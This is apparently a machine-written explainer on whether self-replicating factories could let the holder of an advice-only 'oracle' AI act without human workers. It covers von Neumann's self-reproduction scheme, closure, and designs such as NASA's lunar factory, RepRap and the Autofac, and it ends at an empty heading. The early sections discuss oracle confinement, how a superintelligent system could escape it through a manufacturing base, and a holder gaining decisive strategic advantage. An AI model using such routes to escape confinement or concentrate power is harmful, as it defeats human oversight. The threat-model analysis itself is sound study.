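# Self-replicating factories as a way for an AI adviser's holder to act without human labour

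## What is an AI adviser's execution limit, and how would a self-replicating factory remove it?

A self-replicating factory can make every machine it contains, so it can build more factories like itself, which can do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, and engineers and economists have since studied what such a factory would need and how quickly it could multiply. No system of machines has yet reproduced itself from raw materials without human help, so most of the evidence comes from theory, engineering studies and economic models.

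Self-replicating factories interest writers on artificial intelligence because they bear on how much power someone could get from an extremely capable AI system that only gives advice. Advice has no effect until people act on it, and a large project needs many people. A factory that builds factories might do their work instead.

### The oracle and its holder

An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. The definition comes from *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of how people might control such a system. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that the system is physically confined, has no manipulators, and exchanges only text with the people outside. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, credits Bostrom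 with the name and reserves it for superintelligent systems, but the definition fits a system that is merely very good at engineering equally well.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims without waiting for commands. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), reading-group notes on the chapter about these types, gives the pocket calculator as an example of an existing narrow oracle. Grace also records Bostrom's view that the types hardly differ in what they could ultimately bring about, since each could imitate the others. They differ in how people might keep control of them, and the oracle has an obvious appeal here because its users can isolate it.

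According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a superintelligent system with access to a manufacturing base would have countless clever ways to escape its physical confinement, so its keepers should deny it any apparatus it could use to build such a base. This precaution protects the people outside, but it also means the system can give them only text.

The holder is the person, company or state that chooses the oracle's questions and uses its answers. The holder may not be the system's builder or owner. For example, a ministry could hold an oracle that belongs to a contractor. Grace's notes list the possibility that an oracle works exactly as its designers intended and its holder misuses it. If the oracle is honest and competent, and the holder has a very ambitious project in mind, for good or ill, what stands in the way?

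### The parts of the limit

An AI adviser's execution limit is how much of its advice the holder can carry out with the workers, skills, machines and cooperation available. The limit comes mostly from depending on other people. An early statement of the problem appears in a reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay disputing the idea that an oracle would be safe simply because it only answers questions. The commenter argued that advice keeps humans in the loop, which makes it "a very slow way to interact with the world", and that anyone who relied on it would probably lose to a rival who had gone straight to building robots.

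Slowness is only one part of the limit, and the parts behave differently.

The most obvious execution limit is the number of workers the adviser's holder can direct. A large state can direct millions of people, a company thousands, and a private person as many as he can pay. An AI adviser that produces ten good plans in an afternoon does not give its holder any more workers to carry them out.

Skill is a separate limit, because written instructions do not convey all of it. An oracle might describe a new way to grow a crystal or weld an alloy in complete detail, but the holder would still need someone with the manual skill and equipment to do it.

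Speed is also a limit. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the example of a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a human. At that ratio, one week of computing corresponds to about nineteen years of human thought. But concrete sets no faster, and a builder still needs time to read and understand each instruction. Grace makes a similar point about human oversight of AI systems generally: a daily check might cause little delay, but requiring a human to understand every decision would slow the system badly.

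Secrecy gets harder as the workforce grows. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Most were construction workers and plant operators who did not know what they were making, but Soviet intelligence still had sources inside the project.

Money and good planning help least with the part of the execution limit that depends on workers' willingness to obey. They can strike, stall, resign or talk to a journalist, and their power to refuse has long been one of the checks on whoever gives the orders.

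The oracle's own advice could loosen the limit by making human workers more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough research note, estimates the gain if workers wore cameras and microphones while an AI system watched and coached them in real time. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold overall. Forethought says it is uncertain about these figures, which are based on differences in pay and productivity among present-day workers and firms rather than on any trial of AI direction. The exact multiple matters less than the fact that the gain comes only once, since people would then be working about as well as they can.

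Coaching also doesn't address every part of the limit. It doesn't help keep the plan secret, because more people then know some piece of it. It could make workers more or less obedient, since a camera on every worker exposes shirking but may also provoke a walkout.

### From question to running factory

The proposed way around the limit is to stop asking for plans that each need a workforce and to ask for one plan whose product does the work. The germ of this is already in Bostrom's comparison of oracles and genies. As Grace summarises it, anyone who means to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. Here the blueprint is for a self-replicating production system, a set of machines that together can make all the machines in the set. The steps run in this order:

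1. The holder asks for the design of a seed factory, the first and smallest installation from which the system can grow. One person can type the question. A useful question, though, has to include facts about the site, the local ores and the power supply, and other people may have to collect them.

2. The oracle returns drawings, parts lists, chemical processes, control software and building instructions. It has no laboratory. Wherever the design depends on a measurement that nobody has made, people must run the experiment and report the result, possibly many times over. Forethought points out that data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, and that some kinds of technical progress have to wait for the equipment to run experiments on.

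3. People build the seed factory, using existing suppliers and machine shops. Every part of the execution limit applies at this step, from the shortage of skilled fitters to the risk that one of them talks. It applies to one project, however, and the holder needs to get through it only once.

4. The factory replicates. Its machines take in raw material, make parts and assemble a second factory; the two then build two more. Forethought stresses that individual robots probably could not copy themselves. An array of machines spread over several factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole array would reproduce. People drop out of the work to the extent that the array is complete. If it cannot make its own computer chips, somebody has to go on buying and delivering them.

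5. The holder turns the output to other uses. When the stock of factories is large enough, some or all of them stop making factories and make houses, ships or weapons. This takes the holder's orders and, if the system really is complete, nobody else's labour.

Human work is therefore heaviest at the third step and may be considerable at the second. The claim that the factory removes the execution limit applies only to the last two steps. A holder who cannot find people to build the seed factory gains nothing from its design.

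The fourth step requires something other than the oracle to run the factory, because an oracle, by definition, does not operate machinery. The natural candidate is the control software that came with the design. That software would take a command, carry it out and wait for the next one, which would make it a genie. The holder would then have used an oracle to obtain a genie, and would also have supplied the manufacturing base that the oracle's confinement was meant to keep out of its reach. Keeping the oracle disconnected from the factory would help, but the oracle would still have written the factory's instructions.

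Automation alone would not get the holder past the fourth step. An automated factory needs few or no workers, but it makes products such as cars or circuit boards rather than more factories, so its output stays about the same from year to year. Even a fully automated plant that makes robots is not self-replicating if its buildings, chips and machine tools come from elsewhere. World industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, but it needs human workers to do so. Nobody has yet built a system that makes all of its own machines without workers.

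### Workers against doubling

The combination matters because a fixed workforce's total output grows linearly, while a self-replicating factory's stock grows exponentially. Suppose a holder has a thousand workers, each of whom builds one machine a year. After *t* years they have built 1,000 × *t* machines. Suppose another holder starts with a single factory whose stock doubles every *d* years. If we count that factory as just one machine, which favours the workers, the stock after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*d*).

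If the factory doubles every year, it trails the workers for the first thirteen years. After ten years it has grown to 1,024 machines while the workers have built 10,000, and after thirteen the count is 8,192 against 13,000. The factory overtakes the workers in the fourteenth year, which ends with 16,384 machines against 14,000, and they never catch up. If the factory doubles every month, it overtakes them in the tenth month. It has 512 machines against their 750 after nine months, and 1,024 against 833 after ten.

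The table varies the assumptions to show which ones matter. It gives the time from when the workers start until the factory's stock passes their total. In the last column, people spend five years building the seed factory before it begins to double.

| Doubling time | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers | 1,000 workers, five years to build the seed factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10th month | 14th month | 73rd month |
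| One year | 14th year | 18th year | 20th year |
| Ten years | 175th year | 211th year | 180th year |

A factory that doubles every year takes about four more years to overtake ten times as many workers, or equally a thousand workers coached to the tenfold output that Forethought thinks possible. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to ten delays the date by more than 150 years. In the last column, when doubling is fast, nearly all of the wait is the five years of human construction, so a holder in that position should care much more about getting the seed factory built than about making it replicate a little faster.

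This arithmetic describes an imaginary factory and leaves out a good deal. Sixty monthly doublings would produce more than a billion billion machines, but shortages of material, energy and room would end the monthly doubling long before then. The example also understates what human workers can produce, because it assumes they never use the machines they build. Real workers do, which is why ordinary industry compounds as well. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, with people doing much of the work. A self-replicating system that took longer to double would grow more slowly than the existing robot industry, and its holder would do better to buy robots. Forethought tentatively guesses that early self-replicating industry would double in about a year.

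Whether the route is worth taking therefore depends on the doubling time. A factory that took ten years to double would grow too slowly to be of much use in the holder's lifetime. If it doubled every month, it would outgrow any workforce the holder could plausibly hire, and would do so before most outsiders understood what it was.

The factory's doubling time matters equally for what the holder could do to rivals. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. How large that is remains in dispute. In the discussion under Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that even a ten-thousandfold increase in productivity would give a team with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought this standard too high, because control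 of a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A ten-thousandfold increase takes a little over thirteen doublings, so rivals would have more than thirteen years to copy, buy or bomb the factory if it doubled every year, but only about thirteen months if it doubled every month.

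## How can a machine build a copy of itself?

The arithmetic of doubling assumes that a set of machines can make another set like itself. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann showed that a machine can, in principle, make another as complicated as itself. This isn't obvious, because a machine seems to need a complete plan of its product as well as the tools to carry the plan out, which suggests that it must be more complicated than anything it makes.

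### One description, two uses

Von Neumann described his scheme in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a September 1948 lecture. He imagined a reservoir full of simple floating parts, of about a dozen kinds, and a machine that picks them up and joins them. The machine carries a description and has three working units.

The constructor, A, takes a description of a machine X, written D(X), then gathers the parts and assembles X. A is a universal constructor because it can build any machine that the available parts allow. Von Neumann adapted the idea from the mathematician Alan Turing, who had shown that one computing machine can do the work of any other if it has a description of the other. The description that A uses is a physical object made from the same floating parts. In a December 1949 lecture, von Neumann pictured it as a long chain in which a joint with a side piece represents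 one and a bare joint represents zero.

The copier, B, duplicates D(X) without interpreting it. This is easy because the chain is a single line that B can follow from end to end. Copying a finished machine by inspecting it would be much harder, because its parts connect in every direction and B would have difficulty keeping track of which ones it had already copied.

The controller, C, has A build X and B copy D(X), then attaches the copy to X and releases the result.

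The three units together form a machine, M. Given D(X), M produces X with D(X) attached. Nothing in M's design restricts what X can be, so X can be M itself. An M that carries D(M) will therefore produce another M that carries D(M), and that copy can do the same.

M has to copy D(M) as well as follow it as instructions, because following it alone would produce an M with no description, which could not build another. Adding a description of D(M) to D(M) would not solve this, since the longer description would also need describing, and so on for ever. The description would also be too big to fit inside the machine. When von Neumann later laid the scheme out on a grid, a machine's description took up at least twice as many squares as the machine itself. Copying avoids both problems, because B can duplicate D(M) without interpreting it, so D(M) has to describe only A, B and C.

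The same trick works in ordinary language, as in this instruction: Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it reproduces the whole instruction, because they write the quoted words first without quotation marks and then with them. Programmers call a program that prints its own code in this way a quine.

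The argument isn't circular. A, B and C each work for any X, so von Neumann could specify them completely before anyone wrote a description of them. D(M) is written afterwards, and attaching it doesn't change M.

The number of copies B makes of the description determines whether a machine can reproduce more than once. In the 1949 version, B uses up the original description and makes two new ones. A uses up one of those while building, and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no description left and can't reproduce again. After ten rounds, one machine would have become eleven, and only one of them could reproduce. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 machines that can all reproduce. The population grows the same way in the 1948 version, because B leaves the original description in place.

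The scheme can also make other products. If the description covers both M and another machine F, M builds both and passes on the whole description. An oracle's holder would rely on this to get anything other than more factories.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann noticed that machine tools make things simpler than themselves, whereas living organisms make their equals and, over many generations, have given rise to far more elaborate organisms. To explain the difference, he proposed a minimum size. Below it, he thought, a machine can make only machines less complicated than itself, where complication means roughly how much a machine can do. Above it, a machine can make its equal or something more complicated, and the process may become explosive. For machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted he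 had no good estimate.

His construction proves that a machine can copy itself without decline, but not that every smaller machine must decline or that there is a sharp boundary. The number also depends heavily on what counts as a part. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, his grid design needed about 200,000 squares for one machine and its description.

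Much smaller patterns can also copy themselves, such as Langton's loops, which multiply on a grid although they can't carry out arbitrary computations (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025, *Self-replication and Computational Universality*). A system that copies only itself can therefore be far simpler than a general-purpose builder that also copies itself.

Computing power alone isn't enough for self-replication either. Cotler and colleagues designed a one-dimensional world that can run any computation but can't support self-replication. Its small computers mark every cell they cross, and each halts when it meets a cell that another has marked. Each can run any computation in its own region, but information can't pass between them, so none can set up a copy of itself. Likewise, even if an oracle can plan a factory in detail, the available machines may not be able to build it.

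### Floating parts and grid squares

Von Neumann's physical model, the reservoir of parts, is usually called the kinematic model because it deals with movement. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished work, reconstructed eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four handled signals. The others were a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine would identify parts by touch, since a signalling part passes on a pulse, a girder doesn't, and a muscle shortens. Von Neumann left out energy, intending to deal with it later, and never worked the design out in full.

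At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he turned to a cellular automaton, which was easier to treat mathematically. It was an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every square changes according to its own state and the states of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and building one means sending signals that switch blank squares into the right states.

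Nothing on the grid has weight or wears out, and the constructor never has to find parts, because a new one appears wherever it sends the right signals. Von Neumann stopped work on the design around 1953 and died in 1957. Burks completed it and published the result in 1966. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first computer implementation, which simplified the design somewhat, to 1995.

The model worked out in detail is therefore the one that least resembles a factory. Von Neumann only sketched the model with physical parts, which is more like a factory.

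### What machines have copied so far

In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made a very simple structure, a pair of hooked wooden blocks, that could copy itself. When he shook a tray of loose blocks, they stayed separate. When he added two blocks already hooked together, the shaking made loose neighbours tilt and hook up in the same arrangement. A pair hooked the other way round produced pairs of its own kind. Each new pair could set off another until the loose blocks ran out. The process relied on Penrose to supply ready-made blocks and to shake the tray.

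*Self-reproducing machines* (2005), by Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues, describes a stack of four motorised cubes that built a second stack like itself. Each cube was about ten centimetres across, could swivel along a diagonal cut, and had electromagnets to grip its neighbours. The first stack bent over, picked up more cubes and piled them into the second in about two and a half minutes. The unfinished stack helped to complete itself, and the published sequence ends with that one finished copy. People placed new cubes at two feeding points, and every cube came with its motor, electronics and the whole program for replication.

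In *Robotic Self-Replication* (2007), Kiju Lee and Gregory Chirikjian described a robot that assembled a copy of itself from parts simpler than the self-contained cubes, in a workspace laid out for the purpose. People still supplied all the parts, and the demonstration covered a single round of copying.

The longest run of self-copying came from living cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues put swimming clusters of frog cells into a dish of loose frog stem cells. The clusters pushed the loose cells into piles, and over several days the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters, which could do the same. The process usually stopped within two generations, but clusters carved into a C shape found by computer search kept it going for up to four. The researchers supplied fresh loose cells for each round.

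The most recent demonstration is *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project that again includes Lipson. Each module has two hinged triangular segments with motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. The team calls its three-module robot a trilobite and its five-module robot a seal.

The parent seal collected five loose modules one by one. The new modules lay flat until all five were attached, then folded into a second seal while still joined to the parent. A pre-programmed movement pulled the two robots apart, and the offspring then turned on command. The parent kept all its original modules, so the team compares the process to budding.

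The parent robot needed less preparation of its surroundings than some earlier machines did, but a person steered it throughout, sending commands to step forward or turn and judging by eye whether each module had docked. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each body shape and haven't tested whether an offspring can reproduce.

In all five demonstrations, most of the complexity was already in the supplied parts. Von Neumann had warned that anyone who chose parts too large and capable would "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A cube with its own motor and program is far simpler than a whole organism, but making the cube would be harder than stacking it.

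### Copied or self-built?

If a structure multiplies only when its surroundings do nearly all the work, it is doubtful that it reproduces itself. Cotler and colleagues give the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proposes a test for patterns on a grid. The pattern must divide into a code and a machine, and it must meet four conditions:

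1. The number of separate copies can grow without limit.
2. Most changes to the code show up in the offspring, while changes to the machine mostly don't, because the offspring gets a new machine built from the code.
3. Anyone who knows the rules of the grid can work out the machine from the code, with little further information.
4. If the machine is removed, the code stops multiplying.

The first condition rules out a spreading infection, in which each blank square next to an infected one becomes infected, because this produces one growing blob rather than separate copies. The fourth condition rules out a grid whose rules copy every pattern. On such a grid, removing part of a pattern doesn't stop the copying, since the rules copy whatever remains.

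By this test, von Neumann's units don't count as self-reproducing on their own. The constructor A can build another A from a description, but the new A has no description to work from. The copier B duplicates descriptions but never builds another B. Doubrovinski expects the complete machine to pass the test, but has so far only reduced that claim to a set of unproved hypotheses.

To test the second and fourth conditions, an observer has to change the pattern and see what the offspring inherits. Using an abstract model of reproduction, Doubrovinski proves that observation alone cannot distinguish a machine built from its description from one that is merely copied. A film of one robot making another also can't show which of the two happened.

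Applying a test for grid patterns to physical objects takes some judgement, but none of the five demonstrations seems to pass. Penrose's blocks copy their arrangement to new pairs, so they do more than the dye. But they have no separate machine that each new pair rebuilds, and shaking drives the copying.

Zykov's cubes fail the inheritance condition. Each new cube already contains the program, so a change to the parent's program wouldn't reach the offspring. Someone who stacked four cubes by hand would end up with the same robot. Lee and Chirikjian's robot is a stronger example because its simpler parts left more of the work to the parent, but making one copy in a prepared workspace is far from unlimited multiplication.

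The frog cells contain a real code in their DNA, and the cell clusters come closest to a continuing line of descent. But a parent cluster doesn't copy its DNA into its offspring, because the loose cells that form them already have their own. A mutation in the parent therefore wouldn't pass to the offspring, and they don't inherit its C shape either. In *Robotic Budding*, the operator decides which modules the parent collects, and the process stops without the operator.

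Failing this test may not matter to the holder of an oracle. A factory that built more factories from designs sent by a distant computer might fail because its code lay outside it, but the number of factories would still double. The holder needs to know how much people must contribute to each copy, and the robots fall short on that measure too. People supplied all their parts, and in the newest case they also did the steering.

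### What the logic leaves out

Von Neumann's argument proves that a machine building a copy of itself involves no contradiction. If engineers can make a constructor, a copier and a controller out of some set of parts, they can make a self-reproducing machine out of the same parts. The argument doesn't establish that they can make a constructor out of steel, copper and silicon. Von Neumann told his audience in 1949 that by taking his parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half.

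The largest omission in von Neumann's scheme is the production of materials. His machine collects ready-made girders and muscles floating in a reservoir, whereas a factory has to start from ore or buy its parts. The mathematician Edward Moore made this point in a 1956 article, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) identifies as the first known proposal for putting such machines to practical use. Moore thought that von Neumann's machine would be useful only as a demonstration. He proposed an "artificial living plant" at the seashore that would extract elements from air, water and sand, refine them, make its own wires, gears and relays, and assemble these into another plant. Von Neumann's scheme includes only the assembly step, and how many of the other steps a factory must perform for itself is an engineering question.

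Moore's plant would draw its energy from sunlight. Von Neumann's physical model has no energy supply. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his design also cannot maintain itself, so outside damage could easily disable it.

Von Neumann's model also leaves out the limits of precision. Its parts come in exact kinds and always fit, but a real lathe cuts metal only to within some tolerance. If a worn lathe makes a slightly worse lathe, errors can build up over generations, even when every copy of the description is perfect.

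Von Neumann's proof that a machine can build a copy of itself sets no limit on the cost or time involved. A machine that needed a century and a national budget to make one copy would still meet its conditions.

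## How much of itself must a factory be able to make?

Von Neumann assumed a supply of parts for his machine, but the holder of a real factory depends on other people's work for every part the factory can't make. Closure is the degree to which a production system supplies its own parts, materials, energy and instructions. Only a factory with complete closure could multiply without deliveries, wherever energy and the right minerals were available.

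### What closure covers

Freitas and Merkle suggest testing a factory for parts closure by imagining it taken apart. If the factory couldn't make every one of the parts, it lacks parts closure. They add three broader requirements. A factory has matter closure if it can process materials in all the ways its own construction requires, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure if it can direct all the work.

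The test is how much of itself a factory can make, rather than how much of its products. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations, made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines, and produced finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars, but to copy itself it would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and internal railway.

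A factory that can make every kind of part may still make too few of them, or make them too slowly. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, therefore distinguishes qualitative closure (the factory can make every kind of part), quantitative closure (it can make enough of them) and throughput closure (it can make them fast enough). If a copy contains 2,000 bearings and the factory can grind 1,000 a year, the factory needs at least two years to copy itself, even though it can make every part.

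Freitas and Merkle call a system self-replicating if it makes all its own structure, even if people steer it by remote control. That definition is too broad for the holder of an oracle, who would still depend on the remote operators.

### The regress of parts

When a self-replicating factory adds a machine to make a missing part, that machine can need parts or materials the factory can't yet make. For example, a factory that uses ball bearings needs a machine to grind them. The grinder has a motor, so the factory also needs a machine to wind coils. The winder uses wire, which needs a machine to draw it, and that machine has hardened dies that other equipment must cut and heat-treat.

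Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper based on the NASA study, gave the condition for the parts list to stop growing. Let *r* be the average number of new parts the designer must add to the factory to make one part already on the list. The list settles at a finite length if *r* is less than 1 and grows forever otherwise. With a constant *r* below 1, a design that starts with *P* parts ends with *P* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *P*/(1 − *r*) parts. A thousand parts become 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9.

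The list must end somewhere, because industry as a whole contains a finite number of kinds of machine and makes all of them. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume includes a version of this argument by two NASA engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro. They reasoned that if you took every existing machine apart, you would find a finite number of parts, many of them identical. You would need fewer machines than parts to make them, since one machine can make several kinds. Eventually, then, a new machine needs only parts already on the list.

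This proves that a closed set of machines exists, but the only known example is enormous. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

The regress also makes such a factory awkward to design. An engineer normally starts from what a machine has to produce. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* points out that a self-replicating system has to produce itself, and nobody knows exactly what that involves until the design is finished. The designer has to guess, check and revise. The NASA team drew up a procedure for this, with eleven questions about tasks such as assembly, machining, mining, transport and repair. The designer asks each question once for each of the team's three kinds of closure, and adds machines wherever the answer is no. The team admitted that the procedure was cumbersome.

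### Ways to shorten the list

The most direct remedy is to use fewer kinds of part. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper first presented in 2015, describes the parts list as growing exponentially with the number of unique parts, and concludes that standardisation is essential. William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, had applied this idea to a whole machine shop in 1980. As Freitas and Merkle relate, he started with ordinary lathes, drills and milling machines, and imagined merging them into a single general-purpose machine with one standard vice and tool holder. The machine would only have to make its own parts, which takes a tiny fraction of a good shop's abilities.

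Looser tolerances help too, because a part that needs to be accurate only to half a millimetre can come straight from a mould, without a precision grinder. The NASA design casts most of its parts and uses lasers to finish those that must fit closely. But every copy must still be accurate enough to make the next one, which limits how loose the tolerances can be.

Designers can also use fewer chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary measured the benefit with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil a factory must process to get enough of one element for each kilogram of new factory. The ratio is *R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*), where *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which they assumed was 0.93.

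Suppose a lunar factory is half iron and one per cent copper. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so the iron for each kilogram of factory requires 0.5/(0.93 × 0.132), or about 4, kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so the copper requires about 750 kilograms. The plant can extract every element from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much it must dig. Importing ten grams of copper for each kilogram of factory would cut the digging from 750 kilograms to about four, provided that no other element required more soil than iron.

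Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to dig to get all the elements it needs, for three different mixes of elements. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A simpler mix of 28 elements would need 1,631, and the NASA design, with 18, would need 45. A 100-tonne factory would therefore have to dig almost 300,000 tonnes with the first mix and 4,500 with the third. All three mixes reached 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, so nearly all of the digging was for the last tenth of the factory's mass. Ores on Earth can be much richer than lunar soil, but no single site has rich ores of every element.

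This is the main argument for importing whatever is hardest to make, which is the remaining way to shorten the list. Engineers call such imports vitamin parts, after the substances an animal needs but can't make itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, early studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90–96% by mass, with vitamins such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments making up the rest. Those studies were about factories that made other products, and a factory that also had to make itself might do worse.

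### Four designs

The Foresight Institute observes that most published designs either start from complex ready-made components or try to start from raw minerals and become hopelessly complicated. The four designs below fall at various points between these extremes. People have built only one, the RepRap printer.

NASA's 1980 team proposed landing a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor 120 metres across and build a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate the elements, mostly with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and laser cutters would turn the elements into parts, and assembly robots would use the parts to expand the factory. The seed would make its own mass in machinery in a year, using about 1.7 megawatts.

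The team chose the mass and the copying time first, then checked whether they were plausible. The hundred tonnes it chose was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some equipment couldn't be made much smaller. The smallest practical acid plant, for instance, weighed about a tonne. The team's component estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes and between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power, numbers it called crude.

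The team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still supply some of the control. Freitas and Merkle report that the team specified the chemical elements the factory needed and planned to extract all of them on site, even those for making chips. Freitas was the design's main author, so this account isn't independent. The case for parts closure is weaker than the case for materials closure, because proving it would require a complete inventory of the factory's parts, and the team made estimates only down to the level of subsystems.

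The study states that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years, but these are working years. Its table counts two calendar years for each, presumably because solar cells are useless during the two-week lunar night. The figure also assumes that all the factories cooperate on one copy at a time, so that each new factory starts contributing as soon as it is finished. The stock then grows about 2.7-fold per working year instead of twofold. If the stock only doubled each working year, output after ten working years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year.

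**Lackner and Wendt's desert machines.** In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for colonies of small robots, called auxons, that would cover a desert with solar panels. Some would scrape up dirt, some would carry it to ovens, and others would make or assemble parts. The colony would be made mostly of common elements, which avoids the enormous amount of digging needed to get scarce ones. According to Thomas Bass's magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, the colony would start at about the size of a football field and need nothing from outside except an initial supply of silicon and carbon for its ovens.

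Freitas and Merkle object that Lackner and Wendt listed the elements in desert soil but never worked out which elements the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant would contain, so they couldn't show that the soil would supply everything. The ovens would run at up to 2,300 °C, and hydrogen that hot leaks easily and could explode in air. Bass himself says that Lackner and Wendt wanted to show that the idea wasn't impossible, not to draw up blueprints.

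They expected a colony to double every three to six months. Bass writes that a colony doubling every six months could cover North America in ten years. But that is only twenty doublings, and a colony that started at the size of a football field would then cover less than 6,000 square kilometres, about the size of Delaware. To cover North America in that time, it would have to double in under four months.

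Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, invented RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own parts in plastic. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the design as a partnership in which the machine makes a kit of parts, people assemble it, and in return the machine prints other useful things for them. The team chose printing over cutting because a cutting machine needs a heavy cast base to withstand the forces. They also ruled out methods that depended on lasers or inkjet heads, which the printer probably couldn't make. Anything else it couldn't print had to be cheap and easy to buy.

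In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) describes building a working copy of a printer using a set of parts the printer had made. The copy then printed one of its own parts. By his count, the original printer had made 48% of the copy's parts, excluding fasteners. He thought the share could soon rise to 67%, and eventually to 94% with new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic. Motors, heating elements and some of the electronics would still come from outside. The RepRap project's website later gave a figure of 70%.

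Jones and colleagues published an estimate in 2011 that there were about 4,500 of the printers after two and a half years. If they all descended from a single printer, their number doubled about every ten weeks, with people assembling them and buying the difficult parts. But self-copying was no longer the main way to get a printer by the time of Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016). Hardly any owners printed printers for others, because a mass-produced machine cost much less.

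Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposed the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, directed by AI software in a distant data centre, would operate a small lathe, a milling machine, a heat-treating oven and other tools. An owner would feed in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and the Autofac would build a second shed against its own wall, then fill it with machinery.

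Feynman estimates that copying would take five weeks. He assumes that a human machinist could build a full-sized machine shop in about a year. Machines at a fifth of the scale would work five times faster, and running round the clock would make them four times faster again, but a clumsy robot would take twice as long. Together, these factors reduce the time to a tenth of a year. He bases the one-year figure on the price of machine tools, and a professional machinist told him that it sounded right, which he calls weak evidence.

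By weight, the supplies would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including wire, insulation, abrasives and electronics. Later, groups of Autofacs would build windmills and a steel mill. People would then have to supply only what Feynman calls a starter pack, about a kilogram per machine. That is about right for the last 2%, but the lubricant would add about three kilograms more until the machines could make their own.

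| Design | First installation | Time to copy itself | What it would make | What it would import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes, 120 metres across | One working year, assumed | All materials, parts and energy, as a design goal | Possibly some control from Earth |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons | About a football field; no mass given | 3–6 months, estimated | Everything, though without proof of closure | Initial silicon and carbon |
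| RepRap | One small printer | Depends on the people assembling it | 48% of parts by number, leaving out fasteners | Plastic, motors, electronics, fasteners and assembly work |
| Autofac | 50 kg, one metre cubed | 5 weeks, estimated | Most metal parts, from steel supplied at first | Electronics and other non-steel supplies; at first also steel and power |

These shares measure different things. RepRap's 48% is a share of the number of parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. The Autofac's 2% is a share of weight, and a gram of electronics takes far more work to make than a gram of steel. The Foresight Institute called RepRap about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, reasoning that it makes half its parts and that making parts is only half the job. The hours of other people's work in each copy matter most to an oracle's holder, but none of the four designs includes that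 figure.

### Objections to the Autofac

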